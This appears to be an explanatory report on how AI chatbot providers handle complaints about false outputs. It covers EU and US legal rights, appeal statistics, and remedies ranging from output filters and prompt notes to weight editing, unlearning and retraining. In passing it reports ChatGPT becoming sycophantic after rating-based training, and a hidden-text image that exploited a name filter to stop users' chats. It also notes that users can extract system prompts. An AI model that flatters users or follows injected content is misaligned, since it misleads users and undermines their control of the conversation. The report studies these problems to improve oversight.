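Article 20 requires online platforms to run a free internal complaints system, open for at least six months after a decision. Both users whose posts the platform removed and people whose reports it rejected can use the system. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* requires a reasoned decision without undue delay, made under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Under Article 21, either group can then go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, although the body's decisions do not bind the platform.

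Article 17 covers every hosting service, but Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' material to the public. Those two articles also exempt small companies. An answer in a private chat does not reach the public, so Articles 20 and 21 probably don't apply to it even if the chatbot counts as a hosting service. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't make it an online platform. OpenAI may therefore have to give reasons and offer an appeal to a user whose published GPT it removes, but these articles don't require it to do either for the dentist.

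#### The right to contest under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers fully automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. The dentist could use these rights against the employer if no human considered her application.

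The rules on automated decisions are harder to apply to the chatbot's answer to a patient, because the provider hasn't decided anything about her. She might point to the SCHUFA case (2023), in which the EU's highest court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a lender relies heavily on it. But credit agencies produce scores for lenders to use, while the provider of a general chatbot doesn't know who will rely on an answer. Her right to have inaccurate data corrected is a better basis for a complaint to the provider.

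#### The EU AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that both companies and individuals can complain. For ChatGPT, the authority is the European Commission's AI Office. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those within designated search engines and platforms.

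According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must identify themselves and describe the infringement in detail, and they receive a reference number. The Office must consider complaints in its supervision, but Article 85 doesn't require it to settle the complainant's dispute. It may be unable to help the dentist at all, since a false sentence about one person does not clearly break any rule in the Act.

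Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include recruitment tools. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but it does not include an appeal.

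Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 depends on that classification, so it probably has little practical effect until then. The penalties for breaching Article 86 are also less certain than those for other duties. They depend on national law because Article 86 is not in the list of infringements with set maximum fines in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

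#### Colorado and California

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when an automated system materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care. Someone who gets a bad result must receive a plain explanation within 30 days. They can also ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data and for "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must:

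- have the authority to override the decision;
- have training for the task;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- know enough about how the system reached its output;
- not simply default to that output.

Any provider could adopt this as a standard for its own complaints staff. The law doesn't help the dentist against the provider, though. It excludes search and content moderation, as well as chatbots that only provide information, as long as nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and the terms of use forbid that use. The employer couldn't rely on the chatbot exclusion if it intended to use the chatbot for hiring.

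Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible.

Enforcement will probably begin after the law takes effect. xAI sued over an earlier version of the law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court barred enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. According to the order, as quoted by Proskauer, xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's rules. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) confirms that the pause covers the replacement law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state cannot later punish violations from that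 period. According to Byte Back (2026), the attorney general's draft rules include detailed standards for human review. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing on the draft for 26 October, and the final rules are due by 1 January.

California's rules on automated decisions also start in January 2027. They let people opt out of a business's use of automated technology for significant decisions, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that a business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human reviewer. Colorado's law offers review but no opt-out. Like Colorado's law, California's rules would help the dentist with the job application but not with the chatbot's answer to a patient.

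### Whether individual hearings can scale

Hearing only the complaints can answer providers' objection that they receive far too many flags to give each one a hearing. In the earlier example, a provider received 100,000 flags a week, of which 500 were complaints. At 45 minutes each, deciding every flag individually would take 75,000 hours a week, or nearly 1,900 full-time staff. Deciding only the complaints would take 375 hours. If one in ten complainants appealed and each appeal took two hours, appeals would add 100 hours, and about twelve full-time staff could decide all the complaints and appeals.

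The objection is therefore strong against hearings for ratings but much weaker against hearings for complaints. Complaining should be made easier, and that would increase the number of complaints. But even ten times as many would need only about 120 people to handle them, which a large provider could afford, though a small one might not. Simple cases would take less than 45 minutes, and the Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend people who keep sending baseless complaints.

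Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, raised a different objection about social media in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argued that reviewing individual decisions does little to improve a system that makes millions of them, and that regulators should look at how companies design and run the system. An appeal does nothing for people who never learn that a chatbot has accused them of fraud.

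Citron's article contains a partial answer. The *Mathews* test weighs the cost of extra procedure against its value to one person, but a software flaw affects everyone whose case the software handles. An expensive investigation of one complaint can be worthwhile if it prevents thousands of other mistakes.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body under Article 21, has seen something similar. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes disputes that digiQ, a Slovak association, brought over hate speech that social media platforms had left online. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and the platforms' automated filters had either missed them or never checked them. The Centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases where it could review the post. A platform can use results like these to decide which filters to check first.

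It did much less for the people the posts attacked. The Centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

### What reversal rates can and cannot show

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre made more than 10,200 decisions on disputes about social media platforms. It could review the content in nearly 3,000 cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. In the other 72% of decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Including the defaults raises the reversal rate to 88%.

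MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) put the overturn rate in the Centre's first report at more than three-quarters. That figure seems to include defaults, so it isn't comparable with the 59%.

The overturn rate also varied with the kind of dispute. The Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up and 52% of decisions to remove it. It could review fewer than 150 account suspensions, and it overturned about 35% of those. Among posts that platforms had left up, it overturned 70% of decisions about hate speech, 37% about harassment and 31% about misinformation. Harassment and misinformation are the categories closest to the dentist's complaint.

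The Centre judges whether platforms followed their own policies and does not take disputes about chatbots, so these figures are only a rough guide to what an outside reviewer of chatbot complaints would find. They do show how much such a reviewer would depend on the provider for the disputed conversation. Speed would also matter, because in the 65 days the Centre took on average, many patients could read that the dentist had committed fraud.

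A 59% reversal rate doesn't mean that platforms get 59% of their decisions wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Consider two imaginary providers that each decide 10,000 complaints, with an appeal body that never makes a mistake:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 150 | 400 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 104 | 278 |
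| Reversal rate among appeals | 59% | 59% |
| Error rate among all decisions | 5% | 40% |

Provider B makes eight times as many mistakes as provider A, but their reversal rates are the same. At provider A, 30% of the people with a wrong decision appealed, perhaps because the company told them how. At provider B, only 10% did. People with weak cases also appealed more often at provider B than at provider A.

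Selection can bias the rate in either direction. People with strong cases may be more willing to appeal, which would make the provider look worse than it is. Some mistakes stay hidden because people don't know they can appeal. Organisations that look for clear violations and submit them in bulk, as some do at the Centre, also affect the rate.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The parties cited reversal rates for disability decisions that ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only certain appealed ones. The Court remarked that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness.

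A provider can estimate its error rate by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of closed complaints again, including those nobody appealed. If the reviewers found mistakes in 5% of 400 cases, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%. Reviewing 400 cases at 45 minutes each would take 300 hours.

### Whether an appeal feels fair

Older research suggested that people would value an appeal even if it rarely changed anything. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people given a work target thought the process was fairer if they could comment on the target, even if they could do so only after it was set. They thought the process was fairer still if they could comment beforehand.

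*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment on how users experience contesting a social media platform's content moderation decision against them. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of them made users see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, see the system as more accountable, or feel more in control.

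The experiment measured what people felt, not whether appeals corrected mistakes, and it predates today's chatbots. An appeal that removes a false accusation is worth having even if the complainant still dislikes the process. But the result counts against adding an appeal form mainly to win users' trust.

The participants' written appeals may help explain the result. Many disputed the decision itself, but some objected to moderation in general, to leaving it to a machine, or to the system's inconsistency. A reviewer who can only uphold or reject one complaint can't do much about those broader objections.

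## Correcting the output for the person who complained

Suppose the provider has checked the licensing register and upheld the dentist's complaint. She now wants the next patient who types in her name to read something true about her.

### Why training on the complaint is not a remedy

Adding her complaint to the data for the provider's next training run and closing the case would do little for her. Patients would keep reading the accusation for weeks or months while the provider gathered more data and trained, tested and released a new version.

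The new version might not be better on this point either. A thumbs-down gives the reward model no information about whether the dentist has a licence, so training on it could make the chatbot more cautious about dentists in general, or make it repeat the accusation more politely. A written correction would supply the missing fact, but training on a single example might have no noticeable effect, or might change only the answers to questions worded like the one in the complaint.

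Suppose the training works well anyway. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce the accusation one day and not the next. Say that 100 patients a month ask about the dentist, and that training cuts the share of answers containing the accusation from 10% to 1%. If p is that share and n is the number of patients, the chance that at least one of them reads the accusation in a given month is

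1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A developer could reasonably be pleased with a tenfold improvement, but the accusation would still reach a patient in most months. Nobody knows the 1% figure before the training, so the provider can't promise her even that improvement.

### Two complaints about ChatGPT

European law gives her a claim to a faster remedy. Article 16 of the GDPR entitles people to have an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them "without undue delay". Article 17 entitles them to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully. Article 5 also requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data.

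The Austrian privacy group noyb has twice tried to enforce these rules against OpenAI. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (noyb, 2024) describes the first complaint, from April 2024. noyb did not name the complainant, a public figure, but its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI refused to correct or erase it, arguing that correction wasn't possible. It said it could filter or block data on prompts such as his name, but only by blocking all information about him. According to noyb, OpenAI also failed to disclose what data it processed about him or where the data came from.

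The second case was much more serious. noyb (2025) complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime. But the answer gave his real home town, the right number of sons and nearly the right age gap between the two boys.

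Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. noyb then asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model (train it further) to produce accurate results about him. An order to fine-tune seems a weak remedy, because further training can make a false story rarer without ruling it out. An order that specified the result and let OpenAI choose the method would serve Holmen better.

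Both complaints ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Austrian authority had said it would send the first one there if conciliation failed, because OpenAI has its main EU establishment in Ireland. noyb objects that OpenAI's Irish office has no real power over the model. noyb's page on the first case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025. In November 2026, 20 months after the Holmen complaint, noyb also listed that case as pending, with the last recorded update in June 2025.

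### Six possible remedies

A provider can do more than block a name or wait for a new model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing training data's influence on a model and suppressing what appears in its outputs. Most of the quick options only suppress outputs. The times below are rough estimates for a large provider.

| Remedy | How it works | Likely time | What it leaves behind | What it can damage |
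|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | A program blocks answers that match a rule | Hours or days | A model that still produces the accusation | Answers about namesakes |
| Corrected sources | The provider fixes or drops pages that the chatbot looks up | Hours to weeks | The accusation in answers written without a search | Little, if the new source is right |
| Instruction | The provider adds the correct fact to the prompt | Hours or days | A model that may not follow the instruction | Other answers, if the wording is too broad |
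| Weight edit | Engineers change some of the model's internal numbers to store a new fact | Days or weeks | Errors about related facts | Other knowledge, especially after many edits |
| Unlearning | Further training makes certain content less likely | Weeks | Traces that later changes can revive | Related knowledge and general ability |
| Retraining | Engineers train a new model without certain data | Months | Anything the new model makes up | Useful knowledge that came from the same data |

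### Filters and the name David Mayer

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response". 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect, and that including any of the three names in a prompt ended the chat. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter blocked the model's output before it reached the user. The first name it blocked was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery.

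A filter like this works almost at once, whatever the model has learned, but it can't distinguish between people named David Mayer. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* points out that several people share the name, and users could only guess which of them the filter was for. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, one user entered David Mayer as their own name in ChatGPT's settings, and the chatbot wouldn't acknowledge it.

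The filter also let pranksters and attackers stop other people's chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have understood why. OpenAI fixed the problem with that name within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error.

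A name filter would be a poor remedy for the dentist even if she had no namesakes, because patients who asked about her would get no answer. Suppose 500 answers a month contain her name, 100 about her and 400 about other people, and 10 of the 500 contain the accusation. A filter on the name would block all 500 to stop those 10. A narrower filter that looked for her name together with a claim about fraud or a lost licence might block nine of the 10 and let nearly all the others through.

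OpenAI's reply to Schrems left out a middle option. The company could presumably have blocked dates of birth in answers about him without blocking everything else.

Narrow filters miss unusual wordings. If another dentist with the same name really did lose her licence for fraud, a filter could also hide that from her patients, so it should check details such as the town before blocking anything. The provider also has to keep a record of the accusation to recognise it, which Bogen and colleagues describe as a tension between suppressing information and deleting it.

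### Correcting what the chatbot looks up

Many chatbots search the web or a company's database and base their answers partly on what they find. Improving those sources is attractive because it gives patients correct information, while a filter only blocks errors.

Holmen's case suggests how well this can work. By the time he complained, ChatGPT no longer told the murder story when someone asked about him. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the internet. There is no sign that OpenAI had corrected the model, so the story might return in an answer written without a search. The original conversation also still existed.

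Web search can also cause the problem. If the accusation against the dentist came from a web page, the provider can quickly exclude the page from its results, but only the site's owner can correct it. A chatbot can also get facts wrong when the pages are accurate. heise mentions a former court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal after confusing him with the cases he had covered.

The provider therefore has to find out where the accusation came from. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator CNIL, people may wrongly believe that a model contains data about them when the data came from a search or a connected database. If another company added the database, complaints about it should go to that company. For example, a clinic directory that runs its own chatbot on the provider's model would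 have to correct its listing for the dentist.

An instruction works similarly, except that the provider writes the text itself. Most chatbots have a system prompt, hidden text that the provider adds to every conversation. Listing every successful complainant there would soon make the prompt far too long, so the provider could store a note about each person and add it only when that person's name comes up.

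The note should give the correct fact, for instance that the licensing register lists this dentist, in this town, as licensed. "Never write that she committed fraud" would be a worse instruction, because it would bring the accusation into conversations where it might never have come up, and users sometimes get chatbots to reveal their instructions. Bogen and colleagues warn that system prompts may or may not work and are generally imprecise. Providers should therefore use a note in addition to a filter, not instead of one.

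### Changing the model itself

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues showed how to change a single fact in them. They first found the layers that mattered most when a model recalled a fact. They then treated the weights W of one such layer as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, which represents what the model recalls about it. Finally, they calculated new weights Ŵ so that

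Ŵk = v*

for the new fact v*, while changing the results for other keys as little as possible.

An edit could make a model recall that the dentist has a licence without updating everything that follows from this, such as whether she can legally treat patients. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues found that the editing methods of the time often failed to update such related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better in their test, which is a good reason to try the note first.

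Edits also interfere with one another. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found in 2024 that as they kept editing the same model, it gradually lost earlier edits and eventually much of its general ability. A method that works for one dentist may therefore not work for a provider that upholds hundreds of complaints a week.

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove specific information. Ordinary training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A simple unlearning method tries to increase the loss on the texts the model should forget, while keeping it low on other texts. It does this by minimising

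λ × L(keep) − L(forget),

where λ sets how much weight the other texts get. If λ is too low, the model loses knowledge that it should have kept. If λ is too high, it forgets too little.

Bogen and colleagues argued in 2024 that such methods mostly make an output less likely and do not guarantee that the information is gone. Experiments from the same year support them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the model on some of them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on other facts in the set, even though those could not be guessed from the facts used in retraining. Zhang and colleagues found that storing the weights with less precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, could undo much of the forgetting. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's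 other abilities, the model retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before the precision was reduced and 83% afterward.

A patient who chats with a model can't compress it or train it further. But providers often do, and this could accidentally bring the accusation back. Anyone can also compress or further train an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published.

Newer unlearning methods may do better than those of 2024. In its January 2026 guidance, CNIL notes frequent promising advances in unlearning, but it doesn't yet list unlearning with retraining and filters as a main technique for meeting people's requests. It describes the existing solutions as either very expensive and delicate or imperfect.

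CNIL considers retraining the most effective of these. Engineers remove or correct the person's data in the training set, then train the model again. Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because a model can still produce something that wasn't in its training data. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something much like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's personal photographs of the character.

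This matters even more when the chatbot made the accusation up. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that hallucinations are new content, not copies of errors in the training data. The training set might therefore contain no false statement about the dentist to delete. Deleting the true pages about her could even make things worse, since a model trained on less information about her might invent something else. CNIL's ranking makes sense for facts that a model has memorised, but retraining would be a slow and unreliable way to remove a hallucination.

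### How regulators apply the rights to a model

Articles 16 and 17 may not cover every hallucination, because they apply only to personal data. Jansen suggests that coverage depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. The accusation against the dentist would probably be covered, because it names a real person and reads as fact.

Under CNIL's guidance, the rights apply to the model itself as well as to its training data, unless the model is anonymous, meaning nobody can extract personal data from it. Large language models trained on public sources generally aren't anonymous. The developer may weigh the cost of a request against the harm to the person, and CNIL gives false claims of criminal conduct as an example of harm. In another example, a developer can in principle refuse to erase a public figure from a model that correctly states the person's role, because retraining would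 cost too much. The dentist has a much stronger case, and the cheaper remedies would help her more than retraining.

CNIL also recommends that the developer test the model with carefully chosen prompts. The developer may ask the complainant for prompts that reveal the problem, and should tell her whether it understood her request to be about the training data, the model or both. Under the GDPR, the developer has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex and it tells her about the delay. If it can't retrain the model in that time, it can use a filter until the next training run.

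The guidance favors general rules against producing personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained. A chatbot that stops responding to certain names can reveal who is on the blacklist. But a general rule that removed all personal data would stop patients from using the chatbot to find a dentist. For a public professional, a narrow filter seems better, as long as the provider keeps the list secure and the chatbot gives an ordinary answer instead of an error message.

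CNIL accepts a filter only if the developer shows that nobody can get around it. Few filters could meet this standard if it were taken literally, and Bogen and colleagues think suppression will always be imperfect. They expect regulators to ask whether the effort was reasonable and how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. That test would work for the dentist's case, where the main danger is that a patient will come across the information by asking an ordinary question.

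There is a precedent for accepting suppression. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain links out of its European search results for a person's name, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. But suppression suits a request to be forgotten better than a request for a correction. Schrems might not mind if ChatGPT never mentioned his birthday again, but the dentist needs patients to be able to find her. A task force of European data protection authorities reported in 2024 that OpenAI steered people from rectification to erasure when it could not feasibly correct the data, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

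CNIL's guidance does not bind the Irish regulator, whose decisions on noyb's complaints will probably matter more to OpenAI.

### What the dentist should get

On the day it upholds her complaint, the provider should switch on a narrow filter for her name, her town and the accusation. Within a week or so, it should exclude any page that caused the error and have the chatbot use the licensing register, or a note based on it, whenever someone asks about her.

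The measures work better together. Suppose the register entry reduces the number of answers containing the accusation from 10 a month to one, and the filter catches nine-tenths of the remaining ones. If the two fail independently, one patient would read the accusation about every ten months. The provider still couldn't promise the woman who complained that the accusation would never appear again, but it could promise to keep both measures when it releases a new model, and to reopen her case if anyone saw the accusation.

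The provider should also check where else people use the model. A company that offers the model in its own booking service may not have the provider's filter. CNIL expects providers to give such companies a way to apply it.

None of this reaches the patients who have already read that she lost her licence. noyb asked that OpenAI notify everyone who had received the false output about Holmen, and Article 19 of the GDPR requires organisations to tell recipients about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Having staff read users' chats to find those patients would invade the users' privacy. The company could instead use an automated search to add a short correction to any saved conversation that contained the accusation, without showing any employee who had asked. Some patients would never open the conversation again, but those who did would see the correction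 next to the false claim.

The provider can leave weight edits, unlearning and retraining for later. They may be worth doing if many other people have the same problem, but the dentist shouldn't have to wait for a correction while the provider finds out.

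## Deciding whether a complaint should change the model for everyone

The filter and the register entry protect only one dentist. The chatbot may be telling patients that other dentists lost their licences for fraud, and those dentists may never find out. The provider has to decide whether one upheld complaint justifies changing what the chatbot writes about everyone else.

A change for everyone can be made without retraining. It could be a filter, a new line in the provider's written rules, or an adjustment to the model's weights. An argument against adjusting the weights may not apply to a new rule.

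### Reasons for a general change

A fair provider treats like cases alike. If it corrects an invented accusation against a dentist who complains, it is hard to justify leaving a similar one in place against a dentist who doesn't. But it can be difficult to tell which cases are alike. Excluding an outdated news page would stop the chatbot from copying accusations from it but not from making up others, so fairness supports a general change only for cases with the same cause.

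A general change also helps people who never complain. If only one falsely accused professional in 50 finds out and complains, there are 49 others who don't for every complaint the provider receives. A sceptic could reply that the provider should look for those people and correct only the answers about them. This is practical for dentists, because the provider can check answers against the licensing register. It could draw 1,000 dentists at random from the register and ask the chatbot about each one.

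Twenty false accusations would show that the problem was general, and correcting answers name by name would be a poor fix. If the provider found none, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb for samples with no errors. But in a country with 100,000 dentists, someone who asked about all of them could still get 300 false accusations.

EU law also pushes some providers to learn from complaints. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a post-market monitoring system. The Act's chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* describes this as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Providers must do this "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime and follow a written plan. Complaints are an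 obvious source of such experience, and the UN's criteria for grievance mechanisms already treat them as one.

Article 72 doesn't settle whether the dentist's provider should change its model. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, although the screening tool that might reject her job application could be one. The provider of a high-risk system must find out whether action is necessary, but the article doesn't require that action to be a change to the model, so a filter or a warning might be enough.

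The article may not have much effect for a while either. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and the rules apply to regulated products only from August 2028. The EU will also no longer issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission will publish guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027.

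### Reasons against it

If the provider responds to the dentist's complaint by making the chatbot refuse all questions about professionals' disciplinary records, patients lose something useful without having had a say. But users had no say in the chatbot's present behaviour either. The provider chose the training data and the raters, so leaving the model alone is no more democratic than changing it. This reply to the objection seems good when the complaint is about a false fact, because no patient has a legitimate interest in reading that an honest dentist committed fraud, but it is much weaker when users disagree about values.

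People who complain are also unlikely to be typical users. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily ChatGPT users were more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the share of people who wrote free text differed by region. Younger people were more confident that they could evaluate the chatbot. These associations were mostly weak, and the survey covered all kinds of feedback, so people who complain may differ from the rest in other ways.

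Recruiting a more diverse group would not be enough by itself. Frik and colleagues cite a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on more than 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, and the average scores still hid the preferences of minority groups.

When a reviewer has confirmed an error, such as the chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it doesn't matter whether the person who noticed it was a typical user. But reviewers don't see errors that affect only people who don't complain. A provider that fixed only what people complained about would gradually build a chatbot that worked best for people like its complainants, so it also has to look for errors itself.

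A remedy that one person deserves can be a bad rule for everyone. A filter that stops a chatbot from linking an innocent dentist to fraud is justified, but a rule against mentioning fraud in any answer about a dentist would also protect dentists who committed it.

The provider can avoid this by generalising the reason for its decision instead of the remedy. The dentist won because the chatbot accused a named person of wrongdoing without any source. A rule based on that reason could be: "Do not state that a private person committed a crime or lost a licence unless a reliable source supports it, and cite the source." This would protect her and still allow true reports. However, someone still has to define "reliable source", and the next complaint may well be about a claim that cites a gossip site.

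The risk of side effects is the best reason to hesitate before changing the weights. Repeated edits can damage a model's other knowledge, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. But a provider can also change the model's behavior for everyone with a filter or an instruction, and withdraw it the same afternoon if it causes trouble. Providers also train new versions regularly, so they can include a well-tested fix in a planned training run instead of rushing to change the current model.

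### Where each kind of complaint belongs

A provider can make a change in five places: its filters, the model's weights, its written rules, its evaluations, and the settings it lets users change for their own accounts. The written rules describe how the chatbot should behave, and staff can use them to write or grade training examples. An evaluation is a fixed set of test questions, with a method for grading the answers, that the provider runs on each new version before release.

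| What the complaint is about | Example | Where to act first | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact about a person | "This dentist lost her licence for fraud" | A filter or corrected source for that person | A written rule, and an evaluation with other people's names |
| A repeated factual error | The chatbot tells people to keep a knocked-out tooth dry | An evaluation | The weights |
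| Unlawful content | A fake sexual image of a real person | A filter | A written rule, and sometimes the weights |
| A disputed value judgement | The chatbot calls cosmetic dentistry for teenagers wrong | A written rule | An evaluation, then the weights |
| A matter of taste | The answers contain too many emojis | The user's settings | Usually nothing |

The complaint about the knocked-out tooth is the clearest case for changing the weights. A knocked-out adult tooth has a better chance of surviving if it stays moist, for instance in milk, so someone who gets the wrong advice can lose the tooth. A filter would work badly because people can ask about this in many different ways, and the risky answers don't contain a person's name that the filter could match.

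The provider should still build the evaluation first, because without one it can't tell how common the error is or whether training has fixed it. It might write 50 differently worded questions about adult teeth and 50 about baby teeth, which dentists advise parents not to put back. The baby-tooth questions would show before release whether the model wrongly applies the adult-tooth advice to baby teeth.

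Providers need to act quickly on unlawful content, so they should start with a filter. They can also apply a filter in only one country, which is much easier than training a separate model for that country. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. Changing the model's weights makes more sense for content that is illegal almost everywhere, such as sexual images of children.

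Complaints are most likely to mislead when they concern disputed values. A reviewer can check a licence against a register, but has no comparable way to settle which view of cosmetic dentistry for teenagers is right. If the provider trained the model to satisfy the people who complained, anyone who preferred the old answer could complain next, and the provider would have no principled reason to refuse. The provider can instead publish a rule, for instance that the chatbot should explain the main positions without choosing one, and then train the model to follow it. Both groups can at least read and criticise a published rule.

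A complaint about emojis doesn't require a decision for everyone, because the user can turn them off while other users keep them. If most users dislike them, ratings will show this better than complaints.

A single complaint can belong in two rows of the table. The dentist's complaint is about a false fact, but it may also reflect a repeated error, in which the chatbot invents disciplinary histories for professionals. The provider can correct the answer about her immediately and add questions about other professionals to its evaluation. Turning every upheld complaint into a test question seems a sensible default, because it takes little work and doesn't commit the provider to changing the weights.

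### Turning decided cases into rules

Courts have long had to decide how far a ruling about one person should affect everyone else. In countries such as the United States and England, later judges use earlier decisions as precedents, which they often have to follow. A series of decisions can make a law's meaning more exact without changing its wording.

A provider could handle complaints in a similar way:

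1. A reviewer upholds the dentist's complaint and records the facts and the reason.
2. Staff compare it with earlier decisions. They might find that the provider upheld a complaint from a teacher whom the chatbot had falsely accused of theft, and rejected one from a former minister about a real conviction.
3. They amend the written rules so that the new wording fits all three decisions.
4. Developers use the amended rules to train the next version, with examples about invented people.
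5. The decided cases go into the evaluation, which tests whether the new version follows the rules.

The dentist's complaint affects the weights only through the amended rule. Her name, her anger and her wording never enter the training data. Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022, has a model judge answers against a list of written principles, and these judgements replace many of the human ratings. A provider that trains this way could amend the principles as it decides complaints.

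A provider that follows precedent still has to choose between values. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges and points out that earlier decisions may support several rules equally well, so a judge has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. The dentist's case could support a rule about dentists and fraud, a rule about unsupported accusations against private people, or a rule against any unflattering statement about anyone. The last would make the chatbot useless for finding out about politicians. Someone at the provider has to pick one, but a written decision lets other people see the choice and object to it.

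One way to find the right breadth for a rule is to change the facts and see when people's judgement changes. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, designed a process for this and tried parts of it on legal advice:

- They gathered 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what legal strategy to adopt.
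- In six online workshops, 20 lawyers and law students discussed which kinds of response were appropriate, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and what this depended on. For the game company, it depended partly on whether children played the games and whether advertisers also collected data.
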